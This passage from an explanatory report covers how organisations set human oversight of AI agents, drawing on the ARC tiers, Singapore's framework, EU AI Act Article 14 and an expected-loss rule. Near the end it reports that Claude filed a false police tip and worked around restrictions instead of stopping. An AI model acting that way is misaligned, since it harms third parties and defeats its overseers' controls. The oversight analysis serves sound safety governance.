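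With **payments and professional decisions**, the person harmed by a mistake often isn't the one who chose to use the agent. A company can cap its losses on small payments, so those may eventually run without individual approval. With medical and legal judgments, however, experts may disagree about the right answer and a mistake may stay hidden for years, so a team has no reliable error rate to put into the rule. The person responsible should also form a view before reading the agent's, because the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study readily adopted an agent's preferences.

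### Published schemes

Organisations don't have to start from scratch. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer a scoring system for agents that a company builds for its own use. The company scores the agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, blast radius, the sensitivity of its data and its control over other agents. It also assigns one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. The scores determine one of three tiers:

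| Tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low risk | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs |
| 2: medium risk | The highest score is 2; level L3 or L4 can also tip a borderline case into this tier | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring |
| 3: high risk | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at level L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval |

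ARC also calculates an average score, but the average never changes the tier. An agent that scores 1 on everything has an average of 1, and any higher score already puts it in a higher tier. The method is deliberately cautious, since Liu and colleagues argue that no number of safe properties should offset one dangerous property. They accept that critics may find it too restrictive. In their examples, even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in tier 2.

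The examples also show that an agent's tier depends heavily on who scores it. ARC's scoring guide gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", which would put an agent that makes purchases and payments in tier 3. Yet the illustrative transaction agent scores 1 for authority to act and 1 for reversibility, and is in tier 2. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a limitation and present the scores as illustrations, not assessments of real systems.

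A tier covers the whole agent, so it can't replace decisions about individual actions. An agent that can list branches and irreversibly delete them would be in tier 3, even when it is only listing them. The tier is more useful for deciding how much documentation, testing and senior approval a project needs before launch.

Singapore's government took a less numerical approach in its framework for agentic AI, which asks organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, issued an update on 20 May.

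Following Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI means limiting an agent's autonomy and access to tools, and setting checkpoints that require a person's approval (FutureCIO, *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, 2026). The updated framework combines audits by people with automated monitoring. Its case studies include CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

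Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, along with AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to:

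- understand its abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

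The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date applies unless an adopted amendment replaces it, so an organisation should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on either later date.

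### Approval or the ability to intervene

The schemes differ on what human oversight should involve. Singapore's framework asks for approval at specified checkpoints. Anthropic argues that regulators should mainly make sure people can monitor an agent and intervene. Article 14 is closer to Anthropic's view, apart from its rule on biometric matches.

Anthropic's best evidence suggests that people are poor at approving actions one by one. Its testers stopped only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. Experienced users of Claude Code give fewer individual approvals but interrupt more often. A legal duty to approve every action could therefore produce a record of approvals that involved little human judgment.

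Supporters of required approval can point out that an agent can delete a shared branch or send an email in under a second, before anyone could intervene. Intervention also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Anthropic could have stopped its test at any time, but nobody there noticed Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police for ten weeks. The inattention that makes people poor approvers may also make them poor monitors.

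The two sides are closer than they seem. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and hardly anyone wants a person to approve every file an agent reads. Under the expected-loss rule, intervention works when *d* is high, because there is time to notice and repair a mistake. When *d* is low and the loss is large, someone has to check the action before it runs.

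Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review properly. Anthropic classed 0.8 percent of its customers' tool calls as irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would create far fewer prompts than requiring it for every call. But fewer prompts may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers did poorly even early in a session. Approvers also need a stake in the outcome, knowledge of the system, and enough information to predict what the action will do. No experiment has tested whether people who receive only rare, consequential requests catch most of the bad ones.

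The remaining disagreement is about who draws up the list. A rule that names specific actions is easy to audit, but it goes out of date as agents gain new tools, and the people writing it can't foresee every routine-looking command that will be dangerous in one company's system. A duty to be able to intervene is easier to adapt but harder to enforce, and it lets companies that profit from fewer interruptions choose the checkpoints. The case for a fixed approval rule is stronger for irreversible actions with large losses, because monitoring may detect the damage too late to prevent it.

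### Raising and lowering autonomy

A new agent should at first need approval for any action that could do lasting harm, while the team records how often reviewers correct it. The team can then drop the approval requirement for one type of action at a time, once the upper limit on that type's error rate falls below *R*/(*c* · *L*), the point where review stops being worthwhile.

In the worked example, about 20 edits without a mistake would justify no longer reviewing each one. The database changes would need about 2,100 without a mistake, which would take eight years at five a week. With the snapshot and the automatic check, they would need about 180, which would take roughly eight months. For dangerous actions, then, a good record will rarely be enough, and the team will also have to make mistakes less harmful.

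ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, for example, could begin by only recommending repairs. The company could then let it carry them out under supervision as confidence grows and methods for reversing mistakes improve. If conditions worsen, the company can return the system to giving advice. Zheng and colleagues point out that neither change requires reassessing what the system can do. They consider supervised action acceptable in this case because people can check the output against reliable data and reverse the repairs.

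Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA warns users may over-trust systems that have performed reliably. A team that stops requiring approval should therefore keep checking a random sample of the agent's actions, because otherwise it will record fewer mistakes simply because nobody is looking for them.

A team should reduce an agent's autonomy faster than it increases it, because too little review can cause a permanent loss, while too much wastes time. One mistake in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the error rate only from about 1.0 to 1.6 percent, but until someone finds the cause, the team can't tell whether the mistake was isolated or the first sign of a common fault. The team should require approval again for that action and any others that could fail for the same reason.

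An agent also needs a new record when its model, tools or environment changes. Even a model that scores better on benchmarks may fail on cases that the old one handled. The team can build the new record faster by running the new model on saved cases, including every past failure. ARC likewise calls for a fresh assessment after changes to an agent's capabilities, tools or setting.

Anthropic reduced its own models' autonomy in October 2026. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including the false police tip, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, because approval prompts would have been of little use in automated tests that nobody was watching.
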